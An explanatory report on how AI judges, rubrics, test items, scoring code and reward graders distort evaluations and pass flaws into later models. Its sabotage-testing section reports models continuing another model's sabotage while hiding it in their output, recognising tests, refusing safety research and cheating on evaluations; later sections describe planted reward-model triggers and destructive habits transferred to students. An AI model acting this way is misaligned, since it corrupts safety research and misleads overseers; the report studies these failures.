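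In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then had all ten models score the selections from 1 to 7. Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After controlling for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, they found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. They also cite earlier work by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, who found that much of stronger models' self-preference reflects better answers.

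Choosing story elements is very different from grading transcripts, and removing style may have removed the cause of the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assign about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Familiarity would explain why the effect vanished when there was no prose to recognise, though the reduction doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause.

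Labels changed judges' scores even when the selections being judged contained no prose. When Chae and colleagues told a judge that a selection was its own, it scored the selection about 0.4 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges showed this pattern. Anthropic reported a similar, slight leniency in Mythos 5.1 towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. A developer can avoid the bias that comes from labels by hiding the author's name.

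The direction of any remaining bias is hard to predict. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 prompts. Two other AI judges scored every response out of 10, and the researchers treated responses within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. They measured how often each model chose its own response from an equally good pair in both presentation orders. They then subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated response when neither was its own.

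Seventeen of the 20 models showed a statistically significant bias, eight in favour of their own responses and nine against. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%. Even among the 13 models that could reliably pick the better response when the difference was large, only three were close to neutral.

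These figures depend on which responses the two AI judges rated as equal in quality, and their scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin that counted as equal. Yang and colleagues got similar results with stricter and looser margins. The method also cannot separate a model's preference for itself from a preference for the style it writes in. The difference may not matter to someone reading a leaderboard, since either preference distorts the scores. The results rule out using one standard correction for self-preference with every judge, because the same adjustment would improve one judge's scores and make another's worse.

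### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe three relations between the model that generates training data and the judge that later grades the student trained on it:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or because it learned from the other's outputs.
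- They belong to the same model family.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each model's answers. The three original models judged head-to-head comparisons between the trained copies on two benchmarks with about 1,300 questions in total.

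The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of contests under its own teacher and 40% under its rival's, its average is 50% and its score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The published figure is the average of the two students' scores in a pair.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. For students of Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen. It was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is common but doesn't occur with every pair of teachers.

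Li and colleagues compared the three relations using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between data generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same training prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different training prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the judge's student generated the data for a second student, and the preference was almost as strong after this extra round of training. A developer that removes a compromised judge's direct students from a comparison may therefore leave its indirect students in.

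The score shows that two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already labelled, in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing its student's response was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it.

Leakage rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the related model, with no threshold below which it disappeared. It was weakest on mathematics and stronger on subjective tasks such as writing. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that the judges were responding partly to style.

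The judges could not identify their own students' responses much better than chance, so asking a judge whether it recognises a response is a poor test for leakage. A small classifier trained to identify the source of a response was right 82.4% of the time. Most developers don't publish where their training data comes from, so outsiders often cannot tell which models on a leaderboard learned from the judge.

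### Evaluated systems that use the judge

The judge can also be part of the system it evaluates. Suppose the developer in the running example installs the judge as a filter that blocks every response it flags, then uses the same judge to evaluate what gets through. Every remaining violation is one the judge missed, so if the judge is consistent, its sensitivity on the filtered responses is zero, however high it was before, and the measured violation rate is 0%. If the judge's original sensitivity was 0.90, the filter lowers the true rate from 2.2% to about 0.2%, but if it was 0.40, the filter lowers the rate only from 5.1% to about 3.2%. The evaluation gives the same score in both cases.

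Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated this with search engines. They used 75 systems from a 2024 research competition, in which both people and an AI judge called Umbrela had graded the search results for relevance. Among the top 60 systems, the human and AI rankings ordered roughly 8% of pairs differently. Clarke and Dietz then had Umbrela reorder every system's results, as the systems' developers could have done, and evaluated the systems again.

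The reordering improved the results according to the human graders. But Umbrela's ranking and the human ranking now disagreed on 18% of pairs of systems, and on seven of the ten pairs among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 from Umbrela but between 0.68 and 0.72 from human graders. People had graded only 27 queries, so the exact order of the top systems is uncertain, but the inflation of about 0.25 is much too large to be explained by the small sample.

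In a position paper, *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), Dietz argues that this will happen without anyone trying to cheat. Researchers validate a judge against human graders on the systems that exist at the time. Developers then build the judge into new systems because it improves them. The judge was validated on systems that did not contain it, so its good record is no longer evidence that it can grade the new ones. Dietz recommends comparing the judge's grades with fresh human grades in every evaluation cycle.

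Using a different judge, or several, can catch some of the first judge's mistakes if the system's developer has never used the new judges, but only a comparison with human grades can establish how many. Dietz objects that developers can build those judges into their systems too. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the paper, adds that judges from different families learned from much of the same text.

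### Errors on selected inputs

Someone can also tamper with a judge so that it errs only on certain inputs. Its average sensitivity and specificity may look excellent, and a random spot check can easily miss its few errors.

Even if people regrade every response, they may not discover that the judge was tampered with. In the running example, the 1,000 responses might include none of the kind the judge misgrades. The 3% result would then be sound, but the judge could still fail in the next evaluation.

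## How flawed rubrics, test items and scoring code change scores

A judge that makes no mistakes can still produce a wrong score if the test items, the rubric or the scoring code is flawed. The judge applies the rubric to the items it receives, and the scoring code determines which of its verdicts count. AI models now help write all three, and replacing the judge does not fix the flaws they introduce.

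### Rubrics

A model that writes a rubric turns an instruction into a list of criteria. It can leave out a requirement, add one that nobody asked for, or give a trivial criterion too much weight.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a rubric that lacks a criterion it needs. A user asks for a Total column in one sheet of a workbook, with no changes to the other sheets. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. One response fills the column with formulas, and another pastes in numbers that will be wrong as soon as someone edits the sales figures. Both meet every criterion. A better judge would also give them the same mark, because an evaluator "cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric", as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) puts it.

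Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much accuracy judges lose when they use generated rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, each with a human verdict on which was better. They kept only difficult pairs, such as those where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each instruction, people who had not seen the responses wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks. Seven models then judged each pair without a rubric, with a generated rubric and with the human rubric. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models.

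| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with generated ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, was more accurate with a human rubric than Gemini 3 Pro was with a generated one, so on these pairs a better rubric improved accuracy more than a better judge did. The gap between human and generated rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary responses, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which appearances mislead. Without a rubric, some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

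Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched no human one. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable, but the omissions were harmful. The generated rubrics tended to miss requirements that the instruction only implied, such as admitting that a task is impossible. In one case, a user asked what savings of 120,000 would come to after 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3% over one that asked.

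The omissions mattered most for safety. On about 80 safety pairs, DeepSeek V3.2 was right 34% of the time with no rubric, 31% with a generated rubric and 95% with the human rubric, which stated when to refuse. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy across the benchmark was 48.0% with four generated rubrics per instruction and 46.8% with 32.

Hasanbeig and colleagues found a similar effect in real spreadsheet tasks. They had one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the same workbooks with two rubrics. The judge passed 42.6% of 312 wrong workbooks with a rubric that a model had written from the task and the original workbook, and 29.5% with a rubric that their own system had written and checked against an attempted solution. Their system had also seen how the reference solution differed from the original workbook, which accounts for some of the improvement. Still, the judge's sensitivity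 depended on the rubric as well as the model, so a developer that measured a judge's sensitivity with one rubric can't assume the same figure for another.

Replacing the judge while keeping the rubric can also change scores. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduces GER-Eval, a framework in which models write rubrics and then apply them. The study tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on conversations, general instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model was fairly consistent with its own rubrics, usually giving the same score 70% to 90% of the time whether or not it saw graded examples. Agreement between models depended on the subject. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) summarises the GER-Eval results as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, of 0.7 to 0.8 for dialogue and below 0.2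 for biomedical summaries. In a specialist field, scores may therefore shift after a change of judge because the new model interprets the old criteria differently.

The wording of a rubric may also affect verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict a judge's verdicts better than chance from the rubric alone. This is partly because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The paper also links the pattern to ambiguous wording but does not establish the cause.

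A rubric with the right criteria can still give them the wrong weights. If "does not invent figures" earns one point out of ten, a financial report full of invented figures can score 90%. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 played the panel of five experts that decided which criteria were essential, so the finding may partly reflect the model's priorities.

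Asking another model to review the rubric is a weak safeguard. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 sound rubrics in eight ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the flaw in each version or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, includes security threats among the reasons to doubt a rubric. An edit to the rubric would be especially hard to notice if the judge stayed as accurate on standard benchmarks but gave different verdicts on other inputs.

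### Test items

Models write questions and answer keys, and in automated audits they also write most of the conversation. A wrong answer key favours the model that wrote it, because that model is likely to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and gets the key wrong on 100 of them. If it repeats those mistakes when it takes the test, it is marked right on all 100, while a more accurate model is marked wrong on each of those questions it answers correctly.

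| | Model that wrote the key | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 questions with a correct key | 860 | 860 |
| Right answers on the 100 questions with a wrong key | 10 | 60 |
| Answers that match the wrong key | 80 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 87% | 92% |
| Reported accuracy | 94% | 88% |

The less accurate model scores six points higher. Changing the judge has no effect, since a short program may do all the marking without one.

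Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Silencer* that wrong answer keys were the main reason models do well on tests they write. Seven models each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test. Yuan and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the average for all seven, then compared this ratio with the same ratio on human-written tests. On average, a model's ratio was 0.10 higher on its own mathematics test and 0.06 higher on its own language test.

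To separate the causes, they changed one part of the test at a time. For example, they kept the human questions but replaced the human answers with the model's. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the combined effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of topics accounted for 18% and 11%, and the style of the questions accounted for the rest. They used another model, o3-mini, in place of human annotators to measure the effect of topics, so that estimate is less certain.

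Published reference solutions have mistakes too. Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI agents audit 19 spreadsheet tasks in which solutions from three models had led to a change in the rubric. The agents judged the benchmark's reference solution wrong on 11 of them. These tasks were unusual because the models' solutions had conflicted with the rubric, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

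Missing or underrepresented topics distort a score even if every item and grade is correct. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of chats and 10% of coding sessions, and the developer will release it only if the overall rate is below 5%. If the model that wrote the test made 95% of the items chats and 5% coding sessions, the measured rate is 1.45%. If users divide their time equally between the two, the true rate is 5.5%, which is above the limit. Regrading the same transcripts with a perfect judge would still give 1.45%.

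A model can also write items that suit its own abilities. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this with translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in several languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first.

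Xu and colleagues then replaced the models' grades with those of MetricX-QE, a translation-scoring program unrelated to any of them. They measured the bias in each model's favor as the difference between its average rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two models' tests. With the new grades, the bias for Claude fell from 0.55 places to 0.09, a drop of more than 80%. It fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for Gemini, but only from 0.29 to 0.24 for GPT-4.1, a drop of less than 20%.

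The remaining advantage came from the texts. The instructions asked for varied topics and styles, but each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and models translated their own repetitive text better than their rivals did. When a model had to write a reference translation with each text, it also produced texts that were easier for it to translate.

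Xu and colleagues chose these languages because the three models differ more in how well they translate them. In widely used languages, all three translate almost perfectly, which leaves little room to measure a bias. The experiment included only one model from each company, so it does not show whether a model's texts also favour closely related models.

In an automated audit, the investigator model can change an item while the test is running. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which the researchers had told the investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to try to find misalignment. The investigator changed a harmless task about improving a model's performance in mathematics into one about teaching a model to solve homework problems instead of offering teaching advice. The models under test sometimes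 refused. A judge would have been correct to record those refusals, but the investigator had caused them. The researchers removed the instruction to look for misalignment from some of their tests.

### A setting that cut off the answers

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes in detail how faulty test items produced a convincing false result. Ballı was studying how well AI judges distinguish factual answers from false ones in Turkish and English. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the Turkish answers, and the English ones came from a published dataset. One judge, GLM-5.2, had a selection accuracy of about 64% on 500 Turkish items, compared with 96% in English. This gap suggested that GLM was much worse at judging Turkish.

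The usual checks supported this explanation. A pilot with 50 items had shown the same pattern, and two other judges did better, as expected from their knowledge of Turkish. Ballı then had Gemini write a new set of Turkish items. GLM was 100% accurate on those, compared with 61% on a comparable set written by DeepSeek. Ballı concluded that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing.

Then Ballı read some of the items. In 81% of them, the false answer was just the start of a polite phrase such as "Of course". In another 12%, it was identical to the factual answer, so the judge had no right choice. The rest were other fragments. These faults came from a limit of five tokens (words or parts of words) on a model's output. Ballı had set the limit for the judges, which only had to reply with a letter, but the same code also requested the answers from DeepSeek.

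With a separate limit for each job, 98.8% of the false answers were usable, and GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's items rose from 61% to 100%. The difference between the languages disappeared.

Using a stronger judge would have hidden the fault. Gemini scored 99% on the same broken items, and a majority vote of the three judges was right 96% of the time. A developer who noticed GLM's low score and switched to Gemini would have gotten a normal-looking result from a useless test.

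The fault also distorted the measurement of a real bias. When Ballı offered DeepSeek the same Turkish answer with and without a bullet point, DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 81% of the time for long answers but 43% of the time for answers of one or two words, so the short answers made it look as though DeepSeek preferred plain text.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. If 30% of items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, but if only 10% are faulty, it takes 44. Automatic checks work if a program creates the false answers by a fixed rule. In a small experiment, Ballı had a program change a number in each sentence from a set of 50 true ones, but deliberately made it skip some. Comparing each sentence with the original identified all 20 that had not changed. This comparison isn't possible for answers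 that a model writes freely, because a broken answer may look the same as a short one.

### Scoring code

Scoring code runs the test items, collects the outputs and computes the score. Models increasingly write and repair this code, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for Anthropic. Changing which results the code counts can alter the score even if every grade stays the same.

Suppose two models each attempt 200 programming tasks with a one-hour time limit. The slower model solves 140 and fails 60, taking more than half an hour on 20 of the tasks it solves and 40 of the tasks it fails. The faster model solves 130 and finishes every task within half an hour. To save money, someone cuts the time limit to 30 minutes. Later, a model debugging the scoring code notices that unfinished tasks produce errors and changes the code to skip those tasks.

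| Scoring rule | Slower model | Faster model |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour limit | 140 of 200 (70%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| 30-minute limit, unfinished tasks count as failures | 120 of 200 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| 30-minute limit, code drops unfinished tasks | 120 of 140 (86%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

The order of the models reverses and then reverses back, and the slower model ends up 16 points above its original score. Each change has a sensible justification. Rechecking the grades of the finished tasks would reveal no mistakes, and a new judge would not help because the dropped tasks never reach it.

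Dropping unfinished sessions from a safety test can make a model look safer than it is. Long sessions are the most likely to run out of time, and they also give the model more chances to do something wrong.

Hasanbeig and colleagues had 278 suitable spreadsheet tasks but used only the 259 on which all three models had submitted a workbook and every grader had returned a score. This filter makes sense for comparing rubrics, because each rubric has to grade the same workbooks, but it could inflate a model's own score. If a model solved 60% of the 259 tasks and submitted nothing for the other 19, its success rate on all 278 would be about 56%.

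Scores also depend on how the code combines several verdicts. Because UK AISI's investigator can rewind a conversation, one session may have several branches. Suppose 100 sessions have four branches each, and in 20 of those sessions the model breaks a rule in only one branch, which isn't the last. The violation rate is 0% if the code counts only the last branch, 20% if it counts a violation in any branch, and 5% if it averages over all branches. Souly and colleagues report the three measures separately for this reason.

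Output limits can also distort scores when the code collects answers from the model under test. Ballı notes that the hidden reasoning of some Gemini models counts toward the same limit as the visible answer, which can cut the answer short without warning. A judge would be right to mark such an answer as incomplete, but the score would be a poor measure of the model's ability.

### Tests for deliberate sabotage

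A model could also introduce any of these flaws on purpose. UK AISI has tested whether models would do so when working as research assistants inside an AI company. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* gives examples of what such a model might do, such as adding subtle bugs to the systems that oversee other models.

Each test gives the model a research task, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor for another model. The research might be meant to make a model less inclined to protect itself from change. In some versions, it would alter the tested model itself. The tested model can always do the work badly in a way that would limit the change or shape it to suit its own values.

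In the earlier round of tests, Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. An AI judge had flagged some sessions, but people reviewed a subset and found that every flag they checked was false. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Open refusals like these could slow the research down but don't corrupt its results.

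UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger round, published in April 2026, that tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 on 297 scenarios. None started any sabotage, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. In the full paper of the same name, Kirk, Souly and colleagues add that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. This is hard to interpret, because a model that is holding back can look the same as one that is struggling.

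UK AISI also tested whether models continue sabotage that another model has begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it discussed sabotage in its private reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its output. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5% to 8% of the cases where they continued. The test is artificial, but models do take over each other's unfinished work.

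These results make frequent, unprompted sabotage by the tested models unlikely, but they don't rule out rare sabotage. If a model runs once through each of 297 independent scenarios without an incident, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a model that made 1,000 changes to scoring code would sabotage about ten of them.

That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. When UK AISI asked, all the models in the April tests could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident nobody would catch it. They also had difficulty tuning their judge because they had no confirmed cases of sabotage. Reviewing flagged sessions would not reveal any sabotage the judge missed.

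In a test by Anthropic, described on its Alignment Science Blog, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified the three overt saboteurs among five models and did not flag the two harmless ones. Subtle sabotage would be harder to detect, and five models are too few to estimate how often an audit would miss it.

Models may more often distort evaluations without any long-term plan. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations. A model that takes shortcuts to pass a test might take similar ones when asked to repair a test, for example by deleting the tasks that make it crash.

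## How a flawed grader affects later models through training

A developer that finds a flaw in a judge can regrade old transcripts and correct the scores. But judges and other automatic graders also help train models, and correcting the scores doesn't change a model that has already learned from the wrong ones.

### From scores to habits

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to responses with some irrelevant feature, the model learns to include it. Developers may then use the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning, in which another model learns to imitate examples. This second model can learn the feature even if the flawed grader never scores its responses. If developers later use it as a judge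 or to write rubrics, it may carry the flaw into evaluations that didn't involve the original grader.

Removing the flawed grader doesn't undo the damage. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where *r* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the grader adds a bonus *b* to every response with a particular feature, and responses with and without it otherwise earn similar rewards, training multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(*b*/*β*).

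Suppose 0.5% of responses have the feature at first, and the bonus doubles the odds of it appearing in each round of training. If each model starts from the previous one, the share rises to 1.0%, 2.0% and then 3.9%. Removing the bonus before the fourth round leaves the share at 3.9%, because the corrected reward doesn't penalize the feature.

Real training often passes on only part of a grader's bias. For example, *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a reward model (a model trained to score responses) with a planted preference that appeared only when a document contained a trigger. The paper reports that a model trained with this reward model through reinforcement learning showed about 17% to 23% of the bias measured in the reward model.

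Training on a grader's choices can even reduce a model's existing flaw. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports on models that already had a known flaw. A separate reward model chose among each model's responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen ones. This reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards in 65% of runs, but sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in only 10%.

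### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless habit through several generations of the company's models. After complaints that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was overfamiliar in conversation, staff checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

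GPT-5.4 used the words much more often. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news story about the investigation, reports how goblin mentions changed since GPT-5.2 for the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. They rose 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default, and fell only for Efficient and Professional. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

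This led the investigators to the training for the Nerdy personality. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't, so differences in subject could not explain any difference in scores. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, though that figure doesn't measure how strong the preference was.

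The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, so it did not explain why goblins also appeared without those instructions. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the instructions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. It also found similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

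OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, and that reusing the model's responses as training data could reinforce it. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward or without the creature examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*).

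The instruction suppressed the habit without changing the model's weights. In May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) described a conversation about a presentation in which ChatGPT produced a "spreadsheet goblin" and a "filesystem goblin". The fixes had not eliminated the habit, though one conversation can't show how common it still was.

Correcting a reward can also create a new problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that irrelevant features tend to occur together, so penalising one can push training towards another. For example, a reward that no longer favours goblins might still favour other whimsical metaphors. The developer needs to check the corrected reward again after training, because the newly trained model will write different responses and checks on the old ones may not reveal the problem.

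The goblin investigation also depended on words that a program could count. If the reward had favoured overconfident claims or weak software tests, the investigators would have had no short list of words to search for or filter out.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Filtering by content works only if the harmful examples contain a recognisable sign of the problem. In subliminal learning, a model acquires another model's trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait.

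Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, for example, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then filtered the numbers, fine-tuned a student model on them, and asked the student about its favourite animal. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the published paper, reports that students of GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Students of a misaligned teacher also produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

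The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that the two start with the same weights. If the teacher's weights then change slightly, training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a similar direction, which can give the student the same trait.

Later work suggests that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student, then measured how much those students' preference had increased. The first three rows of the table compare versions of Pythia, a small model, and the last compares Pythia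 with a different model, OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a base model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. This method gives the student much more information, including the probabilities of animal names. Removing those names from the training signal greatly reduced the transfer.

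Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher had an instruction like Cloud's. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Developers therefore can't be sure whether the effect will occur in their own training.

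In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more practical kind of filtering. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing a directory. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, and trained student models on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

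Adding an AI auditor didn't help. It removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate after retraining was 41.8%. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit. The filter itself may have done so, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, and the remaining tasks could have formed a pattern that wasn't visible in any single plan. But larger models also acquired the habit when the filter removed very little, so heavy filtering was not necessary for transmission.

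### Traits passed on through a judge's scores

A judge can pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with instructions to love a particular animal. The researchers calculated how much more likely those instructions made each list, then labelled the highest-scoring list as preferred and the lowest as rejected. Training the student on these labels increased its preference for the judge's animal, and reversing the labels decreased it. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect.

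That method isolates the judge's bias by subtracting the scores of a neutral judge, which ordinary training doesn't do. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score as the reward. Their students, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge that scored the lists was a version of the same model with a favourite animal. Kim and Choi planned 48 combinations of model, animals and method, but excluded two because too few of the lists were valid. They found that the judge's preference transferred to the student in 17 of the remaining 46 at their main statistical threshold.

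The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. But the cause was clear in the two combinations where Kim and Choi tested it. They scored every list with two judges that preferred different animals, then trained both students on the average of the scores. The transfer disappeared, although the students changed about as much overall.

The experiments also included judges biased toward harsh, rude or persuasive answers. These judges sometimes shifted how the student described its own manner, even though they had scored only meaningless words and numbers. In two of the 12 combinations, the student moved away from the judge's preference. A developer therefore can't infer the direction of a student's bias from the judge's bias alone.

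Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in a different model family or from larger judges, including one in the student's own family. This hidden route is therefore probably riskiest when the judge and student are versions of the same model. Any judge can still teach a habit openly by rewarding it, as happened with the goblins.

### Checking a descendant

A descendant is a later model that learned from the compromised model's outputs or scores, or from another descendant. Its ancestry is a reason to test it but does not prove that it is flawed. In one of Dang and colleagues' experiments, three descendants from separate training runs chose a destructive action first on 28.0%, 21.8% and 0% of tasks. The original model, which had no connection to the teacher, did so on 3.6%, so one of the three descendants was no worse than the original.

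Investigators can clear a model without testing it if records show that the flaw could not have affected its training. For example, the model might have finished training before the flawed version of the judge existed. Showing that the judge never scored the model isn't enough, because some of the training data could have come from another model that the judge did score.

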